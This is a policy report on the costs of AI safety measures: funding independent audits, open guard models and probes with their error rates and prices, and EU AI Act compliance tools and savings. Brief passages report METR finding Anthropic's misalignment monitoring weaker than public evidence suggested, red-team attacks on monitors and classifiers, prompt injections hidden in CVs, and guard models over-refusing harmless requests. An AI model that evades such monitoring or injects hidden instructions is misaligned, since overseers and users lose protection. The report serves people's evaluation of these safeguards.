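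The saving could be larger if several organisations accepted one report. If an insurer, a customer and a regulator each wanted the eleven-week study of Anthropic, sharing it would save about €300,000 in auditors' salaries. Appia's criteria could help by setting out in advance what evidence these organisations will accept, but they must also be allowed to see that evidence.

A dispute in the British Parliament shows how secrecy hinders independent audits. The House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The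 committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Byrne's request is reasonable, because some material is too sensitive to publish but can safely be shown to a few people under strict conditions. If regulators and insurers can't see the evidence, they have to trust the auditor or pay for another audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

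Standing access saves time when the same auditor returns. Suppose three weeks of an eleven-week audit go on contracts, accounts and learning how the company works. Four separate audits a year would take 44 weeks. With standing access, the auditor would prepare only once and the four audits would take 35 weeks, about 20% less. The auditor could also start work on an incident the day it happened. However, auditors who spend years in the same office may become reluctant to criticise the people around them. Rotating them would reduce this risk but lose some of the time saved, since each new team has to learn how the company works.

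### Who should pay

Some of the best-known audits cost the developer very little, because donors pay the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. The developers supplied computing or free use of their models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have given it access and free usage. Auditors funded this way still depend on developers' willingness to give them access. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that donations are unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry of auditors.

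The simplest alternative is for the audited firm to pay. The firm can hire an auditor immediately, and competition between auditors may keep the price down, but it can also choose the auditor it expects to be most lenient. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture under this model but would prefer pooled or government money. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, so a dispute would put more than the audit fee at risk for both companies.

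Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives systematically bias financial audits in management's favour. Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar concern. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work there looks much like ordinary contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but an auditor that might later sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

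Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the auditors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. They compare these amounts with the average fees that the largest American listed companies pay their financial auditors.

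The fund could pay for shared methods and spread the cost of auditing according to company size, though it wouldn't make an hour of auditing cheaper. It would also take the choice of auditor away from the company under review. The formula needs some work, because a developer that rents its computing has little capital spending and would pay much less than a rival that builds its own data centres. Total spending on computing would be a fairer measure.

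One precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up with money from companies and philanthropists. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding the fund and want a non-profit to run the expanded fund, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Authorities could object if rival developers jointly set auditors' fees, jointly refused to work with a particular auditor, or used the fund to learn each other's launch dates. An independent manager helps only if it sets fees and chooses auditors without the companies, and keeps each company's information from the others.

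Governments could pay for audits from taxes or charge developers a compulsory fee, as New York will do to help pay for running its AI law. Such a fee stops companies from benefiting from a common fund without paying into it. Public money also frees auditors from depending on the companies for income, though they would still need a legal right to enter. But a new government can cut the budget, and public bodies may struggle to hire enough experts. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight for this reason.

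Insurers benefit from accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. They could pay for audits directly or charge audited firms a lower premium. For example, a firm with a yearly premium of €1 million would need a 15% discount to recover the cost of a €150,000 audit within a year. A 5% discount would leave it paying €100,000 of that cost.

An early version of this model began after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But a fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers at once, while a boiler explosion usually damages one building. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers will need clear liability laws before discounts can work well. Even then, an insurer whose payout is capped at €10 million has no financial reason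 to distinguish between a €20 million accident and a €20 billion one, so its audits may miss the worst risks unless someone else pays to check for them.

### Whether cheap audits are shallow

Some cheap audits have found important problems. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of its models working against people. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have stopped them from publishing. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A longer review of the public report wouldn't have found those examples.

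Access to the private report also mattered when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

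The three-week attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI also found new weaknesses, and cost perhaps €17,000 and €33,000 in salaries. That is good value, but such a short search can't show that few weaknesses remain. The October review was also limited, because the reviewers depended on Anthropic's own account of its systems. If the company had left something out of the internal report as well, the reviewers probably wouldn't have noticed.

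An auditor's skill matters as much as its access, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes, where she also calls for tests that others can repeat. METR's researchers knew which questions to ask, and no client was pressing them to lower their fee. A commercial auditor that wins a contract with the lowest price may send junior staff with a checklist. A developer that wants to save money can safely spend less on contracts and repeated preparation. But it should be slow to cut interviews or access to internal records, because an auditor that sees only the finished model and the public report can easily spend six months confirming what the company has already disclosed.

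## Ready-made filters and monitors

An audit may find that a firm's monitoring is weak, but the firm still needs filters and monitors to stop harmful requests. These run while people use a product, so the firm pays for them with every request. Several good ones are now free to download, and Anthropic has cut the computing needed to run its own from about 24% of what the model itself uses to about 1%. All of these tools make mistakes, though, and a small firm will probably spend far more on people to check those mistakes than on the software.

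### The path of one request

Suppose someone sends a message and a photograph to a chat app. The app first turns the photograph into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with a shared list of hashes of known child abuse images. A guard model then checks the message. The firm can run this model itself or send the text to a moderation service, where another company runs one.

If neither check finds a problem, the main model starts writing an answer. As the model writes, a small program called a probe can look for signs of harm in its internal activity. A guard model then checks the answer. An activity monitor looks for patterns across many messages, such as one account sending the same text to 200 strangers. Suspicious cases go to a human reviewer.

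| Check | Computing cost | Delay for the user | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list of hashes | Very low | Very short | Misses any image that is not on the list |
| Input filter | One run of a guard model | A fraction of a second | Refuses a harmless question |
| Probe | Almost none | Almost none | Cuts off a harmless answer |
| Output filter | Another run, often on a longer text | A fraction of a second, or longer if it waits for the whole answer | Withholds a harmless answer |
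| Activity monitor | Low | None | Suspends an innocent account |
| Human review | Low, but the firm pays wages | Minutes to days for the people affected | Inconsistent decisions |

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) timed many of these filters on the same tasks. Qwen3Guard, a free guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 0.19 seconds to check a request and 0.13 seconds to check an answer. A firm can hide some of this delay by starting the main model while the input filter is still checking the request, but it then pays for an answer it throws away if the filter blocks the request.

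Each check also wrongly blocks some harmless requests. If the input and output filters each block 1% of harmless requests, and they block different ones, together they block 2%.

### The main free components

Meta released the first version of its guard model, Llama Guard, in 2023. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, checks text and images in both requests and answers, according to *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026). It sorts content into a fixed set of hazards. A firm can't add its own categories, according to a list of guard models in *TRACE* (2026).

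OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. A firm using the model writes its own policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. Anyone may use and change the model's two versions for free (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The smaller one fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, but TechInformed notes that the computing power and time it needs can make it impractical to check everything.

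A written policy is easy to change, but the model doesn't always apply it correctly. On OpenAI's own test with several policies, the larger version was right 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A new firm rarely has that many examples, so a written policy may be its best option at first.

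NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit for connecting filters to an application and setting rules for when each one runs. NVIDIA also offers a 2025 guard model that accepts a firm's own risk categories.

Filters only flag content, and a firm still needs somewhere to review it. ROOST, a non-profit, builds free software for this. It launched in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, as reported in Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*. It has two main products:

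- Osprey is an activity monitor that applies a firm's rules to events as they happen. ROOST lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix among its users.
- Coop sorts flagged content into queues for reviewers, records their decisions and reports child abuse material to the American clearing house, NCMEC.

Coop began as a start-up's commercial product. ROOST, a non-profit, bought the technology in July 2025 and rebuilt it so that firms could run it themselves, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Version 1.0 came out in June 2026. ROOST also collects free guard models and added PolicyLM in October 2026. PolicyLM reads a firm's written policy, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but returns only scores, which makes it fast enough for live chat.

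In November 2026, OpenAI began offering approved organisations a free classifier that finds abuse images missing from the shared lists. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images for review than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Organisations must be able to review and report flagged images to get access, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that Coop lets them do both for free.

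### How often open guard models are wrong

Waibl and colleagues, who don't sell filters, tested 24 systems on 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests. These are some of their results, with prices for checking one request at a time:

| Filter | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Delay | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
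| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | $0.08 |
| NVIDIA's guard model | 12.4% | 0.1% | 0.16 s | $0.11 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 25.9% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.6% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Google's ShieldGemma (smallest version) | 81.7% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

Llama Guard 4, the best-known filter, missed almost six times as many harmful requests as Qwen3Guard. Size doesn't explain the gap, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and a version of Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion missed 7.3% of harmful requests. Qwen3Guard's miss rate also depends on how the firm handles its middle category, for controversial requests. The larger version misses 5.1% of harmful requests if the firm blocks these requests and 17.7% if it lets them through.

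When harmful requests are rare, even a filter that wrongly blocks few harmless requests can raise more false alarms than correct flags. If a firm receives a million requests a month and 1,000 are harmful, Llama Guard 4, at the rates in the table, would catch 704 of them but also flag about 20,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 30 would be correct. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 harmless requests it was tested on, but with so small a sample, its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about 13,000 wrongly blocked requests a month.

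Harmless requests that sound dangerous cause many more mistakes. *Exstill* (2026) tested filters on a thousand of the hardest, chosen because they look toxic. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 90.5% of them and the Qwen3Guard models 73% to 82%, while the paper's own guard models flagged 7% and 15%. The paper promotes those models, so the comparison should be repeated independently. Still, a medical or security firm, whose customers often have good reasons to ask alarming questions, should test a filter on its own traffic before trusting the table.

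*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared older guard models with general models on the same mix of clear and difficult cases. All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and a larger version of ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. A firm would therefore be wrong to assume that an item marked "safe" is safe in every respect.

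Hu also tested having people check the decisions in which a model had the lowest confidence. With Gemma-2-9B, a general model from Google, sending the lowest-confidence half to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. Reviewing half the decisions might be practical for an employer with 200 applications, but not for a company whose chat app handles a million messages.

### What a small firm saves and what it still has to do

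Kyodo, a messaging app with a small team, replaced its in-house review system with Coop. Hosting Coop costs $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). That implies a saving of about $390 a month. A much larger adopter estimates that its yearly spending on safety tools fell by about 95%, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*. ROOST chose both examples to promote its own software, so they probably show better results than most firms would get.

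The bigger saving for Kyodo may be in engineers' time. Coop came with a connection to OpenAI's moderation service and a way to send reports to NCMEC, which staff had previously sent by hand. Within two weeks, the team reported 19 cases that it would otherwise have missed.

Reviewing cases still costs much more than the software. Kyodo's six reviewers handled about 5,600 cases in one week. At one minute each, that is 93 hours, or almost €3,000 a week at the €32 hourly wage in the European Commission's study. Cheaper hosting can't reduce this cost, but better filters could by sending fewer harmless cases to reviewers.

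Running a guard model is cheap if the firm has enough traffic. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, checking a million requests with Qwen3Guard costs $129 in total if they are processed one at a time, but about $4 in large batches. A firm with a few hundred requests a day can't fill a batch, and a rented graphics card would stand idle most of the time. A moderation service avoids this by pooling requests from many customers.

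The firm also has to decide what to forbid. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves the categories, definitions and thresholds to the firm. A dating app's policy will differ from a school's, and someone has to test whether the filter follows the firm's policy. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) suggests choosing a filter by its accuracy on the firm's own policy, its cost, its speed and how easily the firm can change it. A public ranking covers only some of these criteria.

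Firms whose customers use several languages need to test safeguards separately in each one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind those in English. *AfriGuard* (2026) found a persistent gap between English and African languages, even for guard models trained on African languages. Small firms that serve these markets have to collect examples and adapt the filter themselves, so they save less.

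A general filter helps the maker of CV-sorting software with only part of the problem. A detector such as PIGuard can check applications for hidden instructions to the model. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, it caught 92.1% of such instructions and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts, at a cost of about two cents per 1,000 texts. But no general filter will detect that the software ranks people unfairly, because each ranking looks harmless on its own.

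### How Anthropic cut its running costs

The best-documented fall in running costs is for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for requests and answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples it generates from a written list of what its models may and may not help with. The first version, from 2025, added 23.7% to computing costs. The second, from January 2026, adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

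For a firm that spends $10 million a year on inference, meaning the computing needed to run its models for users, the difference is large:

- The 2025 version would cost $10 million × 0.237 = $2.37 million a year.
- The 2026 version would cost about $10 million × 0.01 = $100,000 a year.

The saving of $2.27 million a year shrinks the firm's safety tax. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how they got there:

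| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together made the filter better but more expensive. A smaller model placed in front then passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one, but it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it had to read everything. Replacing the smaller model with a probe removed most of that cost.

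As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability of harm. The probe smooths its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate guard model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

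In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the larger filter. The overhead of about 1% assumes that the protected model is Claude Opus 4, which is expensive to run. If the larger filter cost as much per conversation as the main model, checking 5.5% of traffic would add about 5.5% to the same bill, or $550,000. Firms with cheap models can expect to save less.

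Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's headline figures suggest. The company compares an increase of 0.38 percentage points in 2025 with a rate of 0.05% in 2026, a drop of 87%. But *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2025 increase was not statistically significant in its sample of 5,000 conversations. On production traffic, the rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, about a third. A firm with 100 million requests a year would refuse 50,000 instead of 73,000. The system without a probe would refuse only 36,000, so Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals for much lower computing costs.

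The cheaper system also seems to protect at least as well. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in the new one. This is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to show how much better the new system is.

Other developers may still pay much more. Maginative reported in 2025 that OpenAI was using up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning in some launches, which would be up to $1.6 million of a $10 million computing bill. OpenAI's figure covers a different set of checks, so it doesn't show that its safeguards are less efficient.

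### Probes for other firms

Other developers are working on probes too. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which probes often detected problems sooner and more cheaply than filters that read text. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists accuracy and overhead among the problems that keep firms from adopting probes. Accuracy is difficult in computer security because a defender and a criminal may ask almost the same question. Overhead stays low only if the software that runs the model can pass its activations to the probe efficiently.

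*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library meant to solve the second problem. It works with vLLM, a common program for running open models. A firm can make the model wait for the probe's result before producing the next token, or let the probe run alongside the model, which doesn't delay the answer but may let the user see some harmful text before the probe reacts. The firm must also choose whether the answer continues or stops if the probe takes too long.

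This helps firms that run an open model themselves. A firm that rents a closed model can't see the model's activations, so only the provider can add a probe. The provider may pass on the saving through lower prices or keep it. Anthropic doesn't offer its classifiers as a separate product, so a firm using another company's model can't buy them.

### When many firms use the same filter

If 20 firms install the same filter, a harmful request that gets past it at one firm will get past it at the others. Fraudsters who find one weakness could then reach the customers of all 20 firms on the same day, whereas with 20 different filters they would have to find a new weakness at each firm.

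For some dangers, however, separate filters are worse than a shared one. Someone looking for instructions for a weapon needs only one firm's filter to fail. If each of 20 filters misses 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one lets a given request through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% if the firms share one filter. A small firm's own filter would probably also miss more harmful requests than a shared one that specialists maintain.

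Products from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. On one known type of attack, 17 of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested caught fewer than half of the attempts. Guard models are often built from the same earlier models and share training data. The list in *TRACE* shows that early versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were trained partly on the same public dataset. Using different kinds of check may help more than using different brands. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a guard model made less similar mistakes than two guard models did, and that combining the probe with the guard model worked better than using either alone.

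Supporters of open tools reply that more people can find and repair a shared weakness. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that organisations can test systems together and turn each discovery into protection for everyone. Kyodo, a ROOST user, provides some evidence for this. Its chief executive says that a fault was fixed within two days of the team reporting it. Engineers from several companies also tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other child safety tools together at a 2026 event (Technology Coalition, *Initiate 2026*).

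Firms can also end up depending on the same tools when those tools are secret. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of secret classifiers to find new child abuse images. OpenAI published test results for its own classifier, including its weaker performance on images of the youngest children. A firm that knows this can send more of those images to a reviewer, whereas firms that share an undocumented classifier may all miss the same images without knowing it.

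The argument for openness is stronger for Coop than for a guard model. A programmer can often find a fault in ordinary software by reading the code and correct it in a few lines. Nobody can read a guard model's billions of parameters this way, so people have to find its weaknesses by testing it and usually have to retrain it to fix them. Publishing the model also lets attackers study it without anyone noticing. After the maker releases a better version, a firm that runs its own copy keeps the old weaknesses until it notices the release, tests it against its own policy and installs it.

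## Guidance, compliance software and lighter rules for smaller firms

A firm can only choose the right safeguards if it knows what the law requires, and a small firm may have nobody on staff who knows this. Free compliance software and public help desks can replace some of the outside advice that costs €250 to €1,600 an hour. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also lighten a few duties, but at least half of the saving the Commission predicted from them depended on dropping a staff-training duty, which lawmakers kept in a weaker form.

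### How a compliance checker works

A compliance checker is usually a website where a firm answers questions about what its product does, who uses it and where. The checker compares the answers with the EU AI Act's categories and returns a risk level, such as "high-risk", with a list of duties. One checker, run by a non-profit, had about 344,000 visits in May 2026, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026).

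In September 2025 the researchers looked for checkers the way a software developer might and found 45. They kept 12, after removing those that were unavailable, little used, based on an old draft of the Act or unable to assess a product. Companies made six of the 12, and the European Commission made one. The rest came from non-profits, academics and an independent developer.

| Type | Number | How it works | Main weakness |
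|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | Picks each question from the previous answers | Mostly stops at the risk level |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | Asks everyone the same questions | Gives generic advice |
| Chat assistant | 2 | Discusses the product in ordinary language | Can change its answer |
| Technical tool | 2 | Examines test results or documents | Needs evidence that the firm has to prepare |

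The researchers then invented six cases, one for each main branch of the Act:

- an employer's system for reading workers' emotions, which the Act bans
- software for sorting CVs, which is high-risk
- a shop's chatbot, which must tell customers that it is an AI
- a general-purpose model that other firms rent
- a spam filter, which faces few duties
- a model used only for research, which the Act doesn't cover.

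They entered all six into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports.

### What the checkers leave out

The average length of a report ranged from 46 words at one checker to 1,023 at another. All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and some duties, but only four established the user's role. The role matters because the Act gives different duties to the company that makes CV-sorting software and the employer that uses it. A report that ignores the difference may list writing technical documentation among the employer's duties, even though the employer doesn't know how the software works internally.

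The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a cautious word such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is right because the answer can depend on facts the checker doesn't have, but the reports often didn't name the missing facts. Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", only 52 told the user what to do. Most of the others named a duty without explaining how to meet it.

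The researchers also checked whether all 12 tools covered 18 articles of the Act. These are some of the results:

| Subject | Checkers that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | 10 |
| Which systems are high-risk | 10 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 9 |
| Staff understanding of AI | 6 |
| Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight | 5 each |
| Record-keeping | 4 |
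| Accuracy and security | 4 |
| Effects on people's rights | 3 |

The checkers best cover the questions that are easiest to answer, such as whether a product sorts job applicants, which a few clicks can establish. None of the six branching questionnaires covers the requirement that training data be good enough, which depends on the data itself. The study's 18 articles also exclude the one on quality management, which may be a small firm's most expensive duty, so the study can't show whether the checkers help with it.

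Some answers were wrong. One questionnaire treats all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the relevant ban concerns police use in public places. A company with a lawful product would have to give a false answer to continue. A chat assistant classified the same system as banned when it ran on GPT-4o and, correctly, as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a firm could object in the same way to get a milder classification than it should.

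None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the tools could create "a false sense of compliance". For example, a maker of CV-sorting software could correctly learn that its product is high-risk, file the report as proof of compliance and never test for bias. Tao and colleagues didn't measure how often firms do this or judge whether every report was legally correct, so their study is better evidence of what the tools omit than of how often they are wrong.

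A checker is still a reasonable first step. If it replaces two hours of legal advice, it saves a firm €500 to €3,200. But a wrong answer can easily cost more, because the firm may abandon a lawful product or have to add safeguards to a finished one. It makes sense to check the result with a person before spending much money based on it.

### Language models as compliance reviewers

Once a firm knows its duties, it has to write documents showing that it meets them. A language model could point out gaps in a draft before the firm pays an assessor to find them. The European Commission estimates that verifying a high-risk system, where verification applies, costs €3,000 to €7,500.

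*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely ten models agreed with legal experts on this task. Firms rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a model write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems. The excerpts covered eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and five of the Act's requirements. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

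Three experts scored each excerpt from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the system very probably complied. The ten models did the same, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the experts' median using weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of excerpts that the experts scored i and the model scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the difference between scores is squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

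The scores ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5 at 0.849. Gemini's ratings were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and stricter on 1.7%. Leniency is the worst kind of error for a firm that wants to find its own mistakes. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its results on the other three measures.

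The experts didn't always agree with each other either. Their agreement was 0.651 on a different scale, where 1 is again perfect, and they gave one credit-scoring excerpt scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the median may therefore match only one side of a real legal dispute.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a model that made no reading errors could check only the document, so it might approve the description of a bias test that the firm never ran. Real files are also longer than these excerpts, which each covered a single requirement, and a reviewer has to notice when two chapters contradict each other.

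### Help desks and official guidance

The EU runs an AI Act Service Desk and a website, the Single Information Platform, that collects official guidance. In the Commission's survey of early adopters, 72% thought such a platform would be the most helpful measure the Commission could take. A help desk can deal with details that a questionnaire doesn't cover, and if it publishes its answers, other firms don't have to ask the same questions.

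The Commission's table of savings has no figure for either service. The Commission estimates that about 7,000 small and medium-sized firms, as the EU defines them, have at least ten employees and make high-risk systems. If one published answer spared each of these firms two hours of advice at €250 an hour, they would save about €3.5 million in total.

That only works if firms get the answers in time. Under the amended Act, the Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment software begin, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring products after release. It must also explain which parts of quality management small firms may simplify, but the adopted text sets no deadline for this. A firm that starts its quality system early may pay for work that the guidance later makes unnecessary.

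Britain and Singapore have tried similar services. In 2024, four British regulators began a one-year trial of a joint advice service, so that a firm with a question for several of them could ask it once. Singapore has focused more on testing, and in 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains Project Moonshot, launched a pilot that paired companies using AI with specialist testers. Help with testing is closer to safety work itself, since a firm can understand the law and still not know how to test its product.

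### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time before selling it. The firm and the regulator agree on a plan, which sometimes includes testing under real conditions. The regulator can point out a problem while it is still cheap to fix. Under the AI Act, small firms normally take part for free, and authorities don't fine a firm for breaching the Act during the trial if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. The firm must still compensate anyone it harms.

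Each EU country must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either on its own or jointly with other countries. The amendments also postponed this deadline, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). If a country waits until the last day, makers of recruitment software there will have four months to finish a trial before their duties begin.

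The EU's AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, which the European Commission expects from 2028, according to *Digital Package*, its set of answers about the proposal. Small firms will get priority, but few will qualify because the sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms. A small firm that sorts CVs with a rented model has to use a national sandbox instead.

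The Commission planned three posts for running the EU sandbox. It assumes elsewhere that an official costs €60,000 a year, so the staff would cost about €180,000 a year. Together they would work around 750 days a year, enough to help 25 firms if each trial took 30 of those days. But the Commission expects the AI Office to supervise at least 230 systems built on general-purpose models. Sandboxes can probably lower costs for many firms only if regulators publish what they learn from each trial.

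### Where the €225 million comes from

In a staff document on the amendments it proposed in November 2025, the European Commission estimates that simpler technical documentation will save only €2.5 million. It expects another €222.75 million from ending firms' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI. Press reports at the time attributed large savings to simpler paperwork. Bonini (2025), in *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrote that measures including simpler technical documentation would save at least €225 million a year. That figure probably comes from the sum of the Commission's two estimates, €225.25 million.

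| Proposed change | Commission's calculation | Yearly saving | What lawmakers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the staff-training duty | 1.65 million firms × 13.5% that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million | A weaker duty |
| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million | Fixed delays of 16 or 12 months |
| Simpler documentation for mid-sized firms | 1,250 firms × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
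| No registration for certain exempt systems | 1,485 firms × 2.5 hours × €40 | €148,500 | Registration with two fewer items |
| More supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million, for governments | Adopted with exceptions |

The total is about €297 million to €433 million a year, and the training duty accounts for between half and three quarters of it. The training figure assumes €1,000 per firm, and each €100 change in that assumption changes the total by €22 million. The calculation also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, although the duty applied to them too.

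More importantly, the calculation assumes that the duty disappears. The Commission wanted to replace that duty with one on itself and national governments to encourage training. Lawmakers kept a duty on firms, but added that no firm has to guarantee a particular level of understanding. This should save some money, but not the full €222.75 million.

The saving from the delay should end once the missing standards arrive, although calling it "recurring" makes it look permanent. At the Commission's yearly rate, a 16-month delay would save €91 million to €272 million in total.

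Even the small documentation figure seems too high. The Commission starts with 38,000 mid-sized firms, which are too large for the EU's definition of small and medium-sized but have fewer than about 750 employees. It assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems:

38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.1 ≈ 519 firms

The document's figure of 1,250 firms is close to the result you get without applying the 41%. With 519 firms, the saving is about €1 million a year instead of €2.5 million.

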